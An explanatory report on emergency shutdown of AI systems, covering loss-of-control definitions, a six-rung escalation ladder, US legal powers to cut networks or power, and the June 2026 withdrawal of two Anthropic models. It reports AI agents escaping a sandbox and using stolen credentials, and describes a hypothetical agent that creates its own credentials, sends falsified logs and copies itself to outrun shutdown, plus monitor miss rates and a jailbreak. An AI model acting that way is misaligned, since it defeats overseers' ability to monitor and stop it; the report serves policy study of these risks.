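# Emergency shutdown of AI systems: who may order it, on what evidence and at what cost

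## What is an emergency AI shutdown order, and what could it switch off?

An emergency AI shutdown order is a binding instruction from a public authority, such as a minister, regulator, court or head of government, to switch off an AI model, a data center, a network connection or a power supply. The authority would issue it if an AI system's operators could no longer restrain the system, and might have only hours to act. Journalists and politicians usually talk of a "kill switch", which suggests a single lever. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, told Scientific American that the AI version is "a little bit more of an aspiration than a reality" (Hall, *What even is an AI kill switch?*, September 2026).

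The idea drew wide attention in the summer of 2026. In July, AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks as well as answering questions) escaped a sandbox, a sealed environment where OpenAI was testing them, and reached the internet. They used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI startup. OpenAI called the episode "unprecedented", as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*. Some researchers dislike the word "rogue" for such agents. Vishal Misra, a professor of computing, said they "did exactly what they were trained to do" and blamed very lax sandbox security. He may well be right, but a company with intruders in its servers needs them stopped whatever the cause, and a government would be in the same position.

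### Loss of control

The danger is usually called loss of control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research institute RAND, defines it as situations where human oversight "fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, adopts that wording and excludes misuse, where a person directs the system to do harm, and ordinary breakdown. In those two cases an authority can order the system's owner to act, but in a loss of control the owner may be unable to carry out the order.

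The 2026 International AI Safety Report, quoted in Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), defines loss of control more strictly. The system must be outside anyone's control, and regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible." The difference would matter in a statute. Under RAND's wording, an agent that had escaped its monitoring could qualify even if somebody could still easily unplug it. Under the stricter definition it probably could not, and officials might have to try the easy remedies and fail before they knew that the law applied. The term already appears in California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, although, as Apollo Research pointed out in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), policymakers have no shared, usable understanding of what it means.

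### Where a model runs

A model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights, which training has adjusted until the model performs well. Copying the file copies the model. The model can run only when its weights are loaded into the memory of servers with specialised chips, and a popular model runs as many copies at once. Companies often rent those servers from a cloud provider through an account, which has a billing arrangement and credentials (passwords, digital keys and access tokens). An agent also needs credentials for every outside system it works in.

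The servers are in data centers. Some data centers belong to a single company, and others are colocation centers, where many tenants keep or lease machines. Network links run from the building to transit providers, which carry traffic between networks, and to internet exchanges, where networks connect to each other. Electricity comes from the grid, usually with generators or batteries as backup.

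Powerful AI systems run across many computers, so there is "no single plug to pull", as Axios reported in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. The right computers may also be hard to find. Answering users takes far less computing power than training does, so, as Colgan and colleagues note, the sites that could run a given model are smaller, less visible and more numerous than the sites that could have produced it. An official may therefore know where a company trained its model but have little idea where it is running.

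### The escalation ladder

Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses on a ladder of six rungs, with the bluntest last. A shutdown order, as defined above, could apply to any of the last four. The table adds a rough indication of what else would stop at each rung.

| Rung | Action | Who acts | What else stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detection and monitoring | Developer, or the firm deploying the model | Nothing |
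| 2 | Voluntary network disconnection, or revoking credentials | Developer, cloud provider | Work that shares the same accounts or connection |
| 3 | Model shutdown | Developer | Every customer's use of that model |
| 4 | Facility shutdown | Data center operator | Every tenant in the building |
| 5 | Compelled network disconnection | Transit providers, internet exchanges, colocation operator | All traffic over the severed links |
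| 6 | Grid disconnection | Utility, grid operator, government | The whole facility, perhaps with neighbours on the same supply |

Detection fails if the system conceals what it is doing or if nobody is watching closely. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested its automated monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running each past the monitor ten times, and described the results in a report on the risks of Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model. According to Axios, the monitor missed 20 of the attacks all ten times and caught only eight all ten times. Anthropic designed the attacks for the test, so real misbehaviour might be easier or harder to spot.

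Revoking an agent's credentials is the most precise way to stop it. One commercial product, from Salesforce's MuleSoft, lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or an entire company account. But operators cannot revoke credentials they don't know about, and Colgan and colleagues report that agents in testing have already acquired and used accounts and tokens unknown to their operators.

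A developer can also withdraw the model itself. This works only on copies the developer controls, and it takes the service away from everyone else using it. A narrower order can have the same effect. According to *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), the US Commerce Department told Anthropic in June 2026 to cut off foreign nationals from two models, which led to a worldwide shutdown because the company could not verify nationality at scale.

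If copies are running elsewhere, the next step is to call the operator of the building that houses them. That operator may be unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and getting a court order to overcome a refusal takes time. Compelled network disconnection bypasses the operator by cutting the facility off from the internet, though its machines may keep running. It requires the cooperation of many private companies, and one overlooked connection can defeat it.

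The remaining option is to cut the electricity, but backup power may keep the building running, and the agent may have computing power abroad. The law is another obstacle. Colgan and colleagues conclude that American officials could not lawfully cut the power fast enough, and a court order might come only after the agent had copied itself elsewhere, as Heatmap News explained in *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026).

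The order of the rungs is only a rough guide to how much harm each measure would do. Withdrawing a model with hundreds of millions of users could do more harm than closing one modest data center, though the ladder places the data center higher. The ladder is more useful for showing whom to call about each measure and why that call might not be enough.

Colgan and colleagues give four reasons why officials might pass through the first five rungs and reach the sixth. The developer might refuse to act, for commercial or legal reasons. It might be unable to act because the system is already acting on its own. The system might have turned the developer's credentials and monitoring against it. Or the people involved might take too long to agree that they had lost control. Colgan and colleagues argue that these problems could occur together, because a capable system could cause all four by deceiving,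 persuading or coercing the people in charge. How much weight this argument deserves depends on the system. OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials in July, which is one part of such a campaign but far from all of it.

### A rogue agent on leased servers

The white paper uses a deliberately ordinary hypothetical case as an illustration. A developer licenses a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, to a mid-sized firm for private use. The firm trains it further for commercial cyber operations and runs the resulting agent on leased capacity in a colocation center. The license governs what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no way to switch off the agent or the hardware, so model shutdown is unavailable from the start.

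Over several weeks the agent gains unauthorized access to a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates new credentials for itself under the firm's verified billing relationship, and soon there is no complete list of its access, so the second rung no longer works. It begins extracting payments disguised as consulting fees and adapts faster than the defenders can respond. It also sends the firm falsified logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

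Someone might want an order here because the harm is serious and growing, and the machines are in a known kind of place. But the developer has no off switch, and the firm has no reason to think it needs one. The building's operator sees a tenant in good standing and would presumably want more than a stranger's warning before cutting it off.

Colgan and colleagues deliberately chose this moderate level of danger. In a less serious case, the developer or the firm would turn the agent off without any authority needing to get involved. In a civilizational emergency, they suggest, officials might simply disregard the legal obstacles. Cutting the power is also unlikely to work if an agent can set itself up on other machines faster than people can detect it and issue an order. According to the white paper, some agents already seem able to move quickly to almost any device. As agents get better at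 moving, there are therefore fewer cases in which a shutdown order is both necessary and useful.

### Beyond a single building

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper, Vermeer (2025) considered what the United States could do alone and at short notice against an AI that had already spread around the world and posed an imminent and catastrophic threat. He looked at an electromagnetic pulse to damage electronics over wide areas, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI tools to fight the system, and found none of them dependable. The pulse would have highly uncertain effects on the AI, would damage critical infrastructure and could lead to nuclear escalation. An internet shutdown might slow the AI's spread, but it would severely disrupt essential services and would probably be incomplete. The AI tools are speculative and might themselves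 escape control.

Vermeer presents this as a preliminary assessment. He advises coordinating with partners before a crisis so that quick local and national measures are available, and above all preventing the situation from arising.

He is not pessimistic about smaller measures, which he left out of that paper. He told Hall that a local cut-off is "probably technically trivial", and he thinks local action could be enough for the incidents seen so far. At that scale, he worries about motive. A company that shuts down a system loses money and competitive position, so it may decline to use a working switch. That is perhaps the simplest argument for giving a public authority the power to order a shutdown.

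There may be less middle ground than expected between closing one data center and shutting down the whole internet. Gruetzemacher sorts responses into three classes. Class 0 covers measures up to closing a single facility, Class 1 covers substantial restrictions on computing and networks, and Class 2 covers the emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure such as power. He doubts that many incidents would call for closing just two or three data centers. Once a system has spread beyond one site, it is probably running in a great many places and would require a much larger response.

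He also distinguishes stopping a system from removing it completely. An adversarial system might leave dormant copies behind, and officials who restored service before finding them would face the same threat again. In the widest shutdowns, finding these copies could be the most expensive part, because the cost grows with every hour of searching.

### False alarms and missed alarms

Whoever has the power to order a shutdown can make two kinds of mistake. A false alarm is a warning, or a shutdown based on one, when there was no real danger. A missed alarm is a real danger that nobody recognises, or that nobody acts on in time. For a given quality of evidence, being quicker to act means fewer missed alarms and more false ones.

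OpenAI made that trade openly after the Hugging Face breach. An automated monitor now reads its agents' written reasoning and alerts staff when something looks dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes, Axios reported. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The company made that claim in hindsight, knowing what to look for, but if it is correct, July's breach was an avoidable missed alarm.

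The rule makes sense when a company is pausing its own agents and a mistake would lose some work, but it is much harder to defend when a mistake would disconnect a region. Gruetzemacher argues that automatic triggers are generally unsuitable for Class 2 measures because a false positive would be so damaging. He wants extremely confident verification and approval at the highest political level first, but admits that such verification is unlikely to be quick. Nitzberg similarly told Hall that people may have to decide before they have all the information. Somani and colleagues found no clear existing thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response.

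Lawmakers have begun proposing kill switches for AI. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that it remains unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. A government would have to decide who may give the order, on what evidence, and how much harm it may cause to people who have nothing to do with the AI system. These decisions depend on one another. A fairly junior official could reasonably order one tenant's servers stopped on fairly thin evidence, but an order to cut power to a city would need a more senior official and stronger evidence.

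## Who in the United States could lawfully order a shutdown today?

Congress has never passed a law for stopping an AI system that has escaped its operators. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would have the company itself disable or throttle a rogue model, according to DW. As of December 2026, an official ordering a shutdown would have to use a power that Congress created for another purpose, such as wartime censorship, foreign sanctions or responding to blackouts.

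Some of these powers are very broad. The Brown University white paper describes a hypothetical agent that runs on leased servers and has broken into utilities and hospital systems. Most of the statutes below would not apply to that agent if every company involved were American, the threat did not come from abroad, the country was not at war, and the power was still on.

### Radio and wire communications

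The nearest thing to an internet kill switch in American law is section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, which appears in the US Code as 47 U.S.C. 606 under the heading "War powers of President". It descends from the Radio Act of 1912, which Woodrow Wilson used in the First World War to put every radio station under the Navy, as Opderbeck recounts in *Does the Communications Act of 1934 contain a hidden Internet kill switch?*

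The section lets the president close radio stations on more grounds than wire facilities. Under subsection (c), in the official text of *Title 47—Telecommunications*, he may close radio stations after proclaiming a war, a threat of war, or "a state of public peril or disaster or other national emergency". He may also do so to keep the country neutral. Under subsection (d), he may close "any facility or station for wire communication" only after proclaiming "a state or threat of war involving the United States".

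Congress added subsection (d) on January 26, 1942, seven weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor. An earlier Justice Department opinion had found no statute giving the president emergency powers over cables like those he had over radio, although its author believed the president could control cable messages anyway as commander in chief. Subsection (d) granted those powers by statute, but only for war or a threat of war.

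If the agent were running on leased servers, a president could easily proclaim a national emergency. Proclaiming a threat of war would be harder to justify, because war requires an enemy. The proclamation might be credible if a foreign government had released the agent. If an American firm had lost control of it, a court would have to accept a very unusual meaning of "war" to uphold the proclamation.

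A court might accept a president's declaration of a threat of war under Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934. Congress did not define the term, and the old cases are "enormously deferential" to the president, Matthew Conaty wrote in *How terminological ambiguities in Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934*, an essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law. He cites Dakota Central Telephone Co. v. South Dakota, in which the Supreme Court held in 1919 that courts could not review an alleged abuse of the president's wartime power over telephone lines. *Not Like an Egyptian*, a 2011 note in the Texas Law Review, considered it foreseeable that a president would declare a threat of war over a cyberattack if the political conditions were right. But the United States was at war when the government took over the telephones in 1918, so the case gives only weak support to a president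 who cannot name an enemy.

Even with a valid proclamation, it is unclear how much of a data center the president could close. Subsection (c) lets him close mobile towers and satellite links, but he may close other devices that emit radio waves only if they could serve as navigational aids more than five miles away. Servers emit some radio noise, but it is useless for navigation. Data centers send nearly all their traffic through fibre-optic cable, so closing every radio station in the country would leave the agent online.

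Subsection (d) is a more promising basis for a shutdown order. The Communications Act defines wire communication to include the facilities and services incidental to a transmission, and the equipment of a transit provider or an internet exchange easily fits that definition. The servers that run a model fit it less well, because they use the network but are only marginally part of it. Subsection (d) would therefore support an order to disconnect the servers from the network better than an order to close the data center.

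In 2010 the Senate's homeland security committee concluded that the president could use section 706 to "shut a network down", according to Opderbeck. The committee was less sure that he could order something milder, such as blocking one piece of malicious traffic, or give instructions to a company outside the communications sector, such as a power plant. A data center operator might well be another such company. The same year Philip Reitinger, a senior homeland security official, told senators that the section allowed "extraordinary measures" against cyber threats, *Not Like an Egyptian* reports.

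The long-running argument about whether internet providers are "carriers" under the act matters mainly for subsection (a), which lets the president give some traffic priority in wartime. Subsection (d) applies to facilities, whoever owns them.

Where section 706 applies, the president can act quickly because he needs no permission from Congress or a court. Once he has issued the proclamation and made the necessary findings, an executive order allows the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to exercise the powers for him. Congress can end an order covering wire communications early by a resolution of both houses. Otherwise, the power lapses six months after the war or threat ends.

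A company that willfully disobeys an order faces a fine of up to $5,000, under a provision that Congress added in 1951. An individual faces up to a year in prison, or up to 20 years if he intended to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. The fine would hardly affect a large cloud provider, but its executives would presumably take the risk of prison seriously.

Section 706 also has no real proportionality test. The president may act if he "deems it necessary" for national security or defense. *The Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act*, a bill from Representative Anna Eshoo, would have added such a test, according to her office's summary. It would have required an imminent and specific threat to life or national security, and limited the president to the least restrictive measure that would meet the threat. The president would also have had to notify congressional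 leaders and senior officials before acting or within 12 hours.

Franklin Roosevelt seems to have used section 706 on radio. Three days after Pearl Harbor, he issued an executive order on the use and control of radio stations, and the notes to the section in the US Code list it. Frederick Joyce, a telecommunications lawyer, therefore seems to be wrong when he writes in JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* that no president had invoked these powers since 1934. But no president has used the section on the internet, and nobody knows how a court would react if one did.

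### Mobile phone service

Federal officials have a working procedure for cutting off mobile phones, called Standard Operating Procedure 303 (SOP 303). It was created after the 2005 bombings of London's transport system to stop people from detonating bombs by radio signal.

A state's homeland security adviser, or an official at the Department of Homeland Security's operations center, decides that wireless service should stop. The National Coordinating Center for Communications, also in the department, asks that official a fixed list of questions to check that the shutdown is necessary. It also authenticates the request and notifies carriers in the area, and it uses a similar process to restore service. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, described these steps in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2015), a ruling about whether the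 public could see the document setting out the procedure.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, had asked for it in July 2012. The department first replied that it had found no such record, then found it and released a version with almost everything blacked out. A district court sided with EPIC, but the appeals court reversed, reasoning that people who knew the verification steps could impersonate the officials and block a shutdown while they set off a bomb. It sent the case back to the lower court to decide whether the department could safely release any part.

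The court's reasoning applies rather well to AI, since an agent that could imitate an official's voice or use his credentials might start a false shutdown or cancel a real one. But the secrecy also keeps outsiders from reading the questions used to determine whether a shutdown is necessary. EPIC was worried about protests, and *FOIA Cases*, its account of the litigation, described the document as a policy for disrupting wireless networks "during a peaceful protest".

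The protest in question was probably the one in San Francisco in August 2011, after a transit officer shot and killed a homeless man. Bay Area Rapid Transit, the local rail system, cut off mobile service in several stations for three hours. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's history of the case, *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. Department of Homeland Security*, reports that the rail system "supposedly" used SOP 303 to do it.

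The protocol is useful for an AI emergency mainly as a model, because it sets out in advance who decides, who checks and who restores service. But the department describes it as voluntary, so it is not quite a shutdown order. It also applies to mobile networks, which a data center barely needs.

### Foreign threats and sanctions

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, or IEEPA, is the main law behind American sanctions. Once the president declares a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat", he may block or prohibit the use of property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. He can do this within hours and without going to court.

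The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) requires that the threat have its source wholly or substantially outside the United States. An American model that an American firm runs in the United States doesn't meet that condition, however dangerous it becomes. Copying itself to a server in another country would not obviously change that. IEEPA would be useful if a foreign intelligence service had stolen the weights, or if a foreign customer had leased the servers and released the agent. Export controls, which the Commerce Department used against Anthropic in June 2026, have a similar foreign focus.

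In February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled in Learning Resources v. Trump that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) did not authorize the president's emergency tariffs. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) says the court used the major questions doctrine, under which judges are skeptical when the executive claims a vast power based on ambiguous wording.

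The ruling probably still allows a narrow AI order. Blocking a foreign company's use of some American servers is close to what sanctions officials routinely do, and the statute uses the words "block" and "prohibit" but never mentions tariffs. An order to close a whole cloud provider because a few of its customers were foreign would be more like the tariffs and much more open to the same objection.

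IEEPA also has exceptions for personal communications and for informational materials, such as publications and films. Federal judges relied on those exceptions in 2020 to block restrictions on the video app TikTok. A company whose model generates text for users would surely make the same argument.

### Defense production

The Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, gives the president broad authority over private industry for national defense. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic, which was refusing to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Hegseth wanted to obtain a model, not shut one down, but the dispute led lawyers to examine how much power the act gives the government over an AI company.

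Title I of the act lets the government put its orders ahead of a supplier's other orders, force a company to accept a contract, and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions the president considers necessary. Officials use the priority power regularly. They have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, according to James Baker, a former military appeals judge whose work Rozenshtein cites. However, both the Trump and Biden administrations used it to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic.

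A government lawyer could try to base a shutdown order on the allocation power, since data centers are facilities. The president could allocate the servers that host the agent to some defense purpose, on condition that the operator first remove whatever is running on them. There is some precedent, since rationing aluminum and copper in the 1950s meant denying them to civilian manufacturers. But the government wanted the metal then, whereas here it would be requisitioning machines it didn't need, only to stop somebody else from using them. Rozenshtein thinks use of the act becomes harder to defend the further a demand goes beyond priority access to existing products, and this demand goes well beyond that.

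A company would probably obey the order at first, because violating the act carries criminal penalties, while asking a court for a temporary restraining order. Judges can sometimes grant one within days, but that might still give the government enough time if it only needed to stop the agent over a weekend.

The extension that Rozenshtein describes ran only through September 2026, so Title I can now support an order only if Congress has renewed it again.

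### Electricity

The Department of Energy has a fast emergency power, but its purpose is to keep electricity flowing. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the department order temporary connections of power plants and transmission lines in a war or an emergency. The department's 1981 regulations define an emergency as "an unexpected inadequate supply of electric energy". Storms, equipment failures, fuel shortages and sudden jumps in demand can qualify. An AI agent breaking into hospitals would not qualify if the electricity supply remained adequate.

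For decades the department used section 202(c) sparingly, as Klass and Owen (2026) show in *The President and the Power Grid*. It issued no orders in the first 20 years after it wrote the regulations, and it then acted only when a utility, a state or a grid operator asked. But in May 2025, a week before a 63-year-old coal plant in Michigan was due to retire, the department ordered the utility to keep it open, though neither the plant's owner nor the regional grid operator had asked. By the end of the year the order had cost the utility $135 million, and several states and environmental groups were challenging it in court.

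The Michigan order shows that the department can act over a holiday weekend, that a utility will comply at once, and that officials are willing to stretch the meaning of "emergency". A future energy secretary might try to stretch it again to order a shutdown, but would have to treat a power to connect things as a power to disconnect them, which even the Michigan order did not do.

No statute today gives the president the kind of sweeping control over data centers that a wartime statute gave President Wilson over fuel in the First World War. The federal government used that authority to impose "Heatless Mondays", on which the owners of certain buildings could not heat them.

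Section 215A, which Congress added to the Federal Power Act in 2015, is a better fit. The president must identify a "grid security emergency" in writing. The definition covers a malicious electronic act that disrupts, or is about to disrupt, the computers and networks on which the grid's reliability depends. The energy secretary may then order whatever emergency measures he judges necessary to protect the grid, without notice or a hearing. An order lasts up to 15 days, and he can renew it.

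The hypothetical agent has broken into utilities, so this power might be available. If the agent were about to interfere with the systems that control the grid, the secretary could plausibly order the local utility to disconnect the building it was running in, but he probably could not if it had only stolen money from the utilities' billing departments. Congress wrote "malicious" with human attackers in mind, so a court might also have to decide whether the word covers software when no person intended the harm.

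A Texas law, SB 6, lets the state's grid operator, ERCOT, remotely disconnect data centers and other large users when the grid is under extreme stress, according to Inside Climate News's *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers*. Governor Greg Abbott signed the law in June 2025. Large users that connect after 2025 must install the equipment for this. ERCOT can also tell them to reduce their consumption or switch to their own generators, according to Data Center Frontier's *Texas Senate Bill 6*.

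The remote cut-off would be useful in an AI emergency, but the law allows it only in a grid emergency, and the grid may be healthy while the agent does its damage. Data Center Frontier reports that the law also requires 24 hours' notice. If that applies to the remote cut-off, it would be of little use against anything that can copy itself within hours. An order to use backup generators would not affect the agent, since it would keep running on their power.

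Other states can't easily copy Texas. ERCOT operates within a single state and answers to its legislature, as E&E News noted in *Rulemakers play catch-up as data centers multiply*, while most other large grid operators serve several states under federal rules. PJM, the largest grid operator in the country, has made a similar proposal, the Associated Press reported, which suggests that it did not already have the authority. The proposal dealt with electricity shortages, not AI.

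### Could officials cut the power in time?

Colgan and colleagues concluded that a data center could not lawfully be disconnected from the grid, and called disconnection "at best a weak backstop". As Heatmap News summarized it, the grid's rules don't provide for suddenly disconnecting an industrial facility, and were not written for a building whose computers could harm people thousands of miles away.

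The statutes mostly support this conclusion. Section 202(c) is for shortages, SB 6 is for emergencies on one state's grid, and section 706 covers communications, not electricity. But the conclusion looks too strong when the agent is attacking the grid itself, because section 215A gives the energy secretary a respectable argument for acting within hours. This exception is serious, since an attack on the grid is among the things people fear most from a rogue AI. It still doesn't cover an agent that is emptying bank accounts or shutting down hospitals.

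Even a lawful order might not shut down a data center. Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in which data centers lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. An official would therefore also need authority over the backup generators, which an order to a utility would not cover.

### Federal computers

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can quickly order machines off a network. In December 2020, after hackers compromised a widely used network-management product from SolarWinds, CISA told federal agencies to disconnect or power down the affected versions immediately.

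CISA's emergency directives bind only civilian federal agencies, and they cover systems that contractors run for those agencies. CISA could use one to stop every civilian department from using a rogue agent, which might be worth doing. It could not use one to compel the military or a private colocation center, hospital or bank, for which a directive is only a strong recommendation.

### Going to court

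If private companies won't act voluntarily, the realistic way to get a shutdown is through the courts, according to Colgan and colleagues. A judge can issue an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it. In an emergency, federal rules allow a judge to issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, if sworn evidence shows that immediate and irreparable harm would occur before that side could be heard. The order lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it.

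The Coreflood case is a good precedent for using a court order against software. In April 2011 a federal court in Connecticut let the Justice Department take over the servers controlling Coreflood, a network of computers infected by criminals, and send those computers a command to stop the malware. Nobody had to cut the power, and the owners could keep using their computers.

A judge can sign an order quickly, but preparing the case takes time. Government lawyers must identify a legal basis for the claim and name someone to receive the order, since they can't sue the agent. They must also show what the agent is doing and where. In the hypothetical case, the firm's own logs conflict with their account, and the building's operator has no evidence either way. A judge would be right to ask questions, but the agent may copy itself elsewhere before they are answered.

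A court may also hesitate to order a third party to help. In 2015 and 2016 the government used the All Writs Act, a law that fills procedural gaps, to ask judges to compel Apple to write software to unlock iPhones. Rozenshtein recounts that one magistrate judge in New York refused because he thought the government wanted a power that Congress had chosen not to give it. Switching off a rack of servers requires far less of a company than writing new software, so a data center operator would have a weaker objection than Apple did, though one still worth hearing.

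### A president without a statute

A president who decided he couldn't wait might give the order on his own constitutional authority. The leading case on that authority is Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer. In April 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do it.

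Lawyers mostly remember the case for a concurring opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who measured a president's power by what Congress had done. The president's power is strongest when he acts with Congress's authorization, and Jackson would put a heavy burden of persuasion on anyone who challenged him then. When Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the result is uncertain and depends largely on events. The president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress.

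*Not Like an Egyptian* applies Jackson's test to section 706 and concludes that a president's position is strongest once he has proclaimed a war or a threat of war. Without that proclamation, his position would be much weaker. Congress let him close radio stations in any national emergency but did not extend that power to wires, so a judge could easily conclude that Congress had refused it. The test also casts doubt on the Justice Department's old opinion that the president could control cables as commander in chief, since that opinion predates both subsection (d) and the case in which Jackson set out the test.

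The president's legal case for cutting off electricity also looks weak, because Congress has divided authority over the grid among the energy department, federal regulators and the states, and has attached conditions to each emergency power. He may have a stronger case for ordering the servers themselves shut down, since Congress has said very little about them. Many judges would be reluctant to rule that he could not act if an AI agent were disabling hospitals at that moment. They would probably be less reluctant if the evidence were thin and the target were a company he had been quarreling with.

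In practice, a data center operator might obey the order whether or not it was lawful. Rozenshtein quotes Baker's remark that "the availability of potential authority" can be enough leverage for a government to get its way. If the White House called about a dangerous tenant, the operator would probably comply and leave the legal dispute for later. But if the order turned out to be unlawful, tenants who lost their service might sue the operator. Section 706 protects carriers from liability when they give priority to government traffic in wartime, and it contains no similar protection for a company that closes a facility. A cautious operator could therefore insist on seeing the legal basis first.

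| Power | Who gives the order | Trigger | How fast | Where it fails in a domestic AI emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 706(c), radio | President, or White House science director after a proclamation | War, threat of war, disaster or other national emergency, or protecting neutrality | Hours | Data centers rely on cables |
| Section 706(d), wires | Same | War or threat of war | Hours | No enemy to name; may not cover servers |
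| SOP 303 | State or federal homeland security officials | Critical emergency, such as a radio-controlled bomb | Officials designed it for emergencies | Voluntary; mobile service only |
| IEEPA | President | National emergency over a threat from abroad | Hours | The threat is domestic |
| Defense Production Act, Title I | President or delegated agency | Needs of national defense | Hours to days | Untested for stopping a service; needs renewal after September 2026 |
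| Federal Power Act 202(c) | Energy department | War or electricity emergency | Hours | Its purpose is to maintain supply |
| Federal Power Act 215A | Energy secretary, after a written finding by the president | Attack on the grid, or imminent danger of one | Hours | Does not cover harm to other targets |
| Texas SB 6 | ERCOT | Extreme stress on the grid | Remote, though possibly after 24 hours' notice | One state; the grid may be healthy |
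| CISA emergency directive | CISA | Threat to federal information systems | Hours | Binds only civilian federal agencies |
| Court injunction | Judge, at the request of the government or a victim | Evidence of immediate and irreparable harm | Possibly a day once the evidence is ready | Slow to prepare; needs a known defendant |
| President's own authority | President | None in statute | Immediate | Weak wherever Congress has set conditions |

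## What happened when the US government forced two AI models offline in June 2026?

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export law to make Anthropic withdraw its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from all users worldwide. The government had applied export controls to the chips used to train AI models but never to a model, as Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) note in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*.

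### From release to restoration

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday, June 9. They share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organizations, its Project Glasswing partners, for defensive work. Fable 5 was for the general public and had filters to block requests resembling hacking. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) quotes a source close to the company as saying that Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and that the government had not objected.

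On Thursday night Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials after its researchers found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak"). At least five other companies called officials that night or the next morning. Officials then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. At 1 p.m. on Friday, according to an Anthropic source, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat" that it did not describe. Both models were still online when the deadline passed.

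Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m., according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told the company that it needed a license to give either model to any "foreign person" anywhere, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He gave no reason for the restriction, News Times reported in *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

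On June 26, Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, as Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. He lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored access on July 1, according to its own account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Other accounts give slightly different dates. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) dates Fable 5's public return to June 30, when the controls ended, although users waited a few hours longer for access. The usual figure of 18 days also runs from the letter to the end of the controls.

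### The legal basis

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers export controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It usually publishes its rules, but it can instead send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that the company needs a license for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement applies immediately, without a hearing or public comment. The bureau has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. It had never sent one as broad as its letter to Anthropic, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

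The June 12 letter therefore did not literally order a shutdown. Anthropic could have applied for licenses, although applications under the regulation the bureau cited face a presumption of denial.

Bloomberg published the letter on June 16. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions the letter cited, one of which is a regulation on military intelligence. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, the bureau may require a license when there is an "unacceptable risk" that military intelligence services in China, Russia and a few other countries will use an item. The order also covered Canadians and Danes, which makes this regulation an odd basis for it.

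The other provision, in the U.S. Code's *Title 50*, deals with emerging technologies. It allows interim controls "by informing a person that a license is required", but only for technologies identified through an interagency process with a notice and comment period. In a letter from the Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether his department had followed that process.

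Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026). He said that "is informed" letters do not need the sign-offs that license applications do. He may be right about the letters, but the four members had asked about an earlier step, when the agencies decide whether a technology should be controlled.

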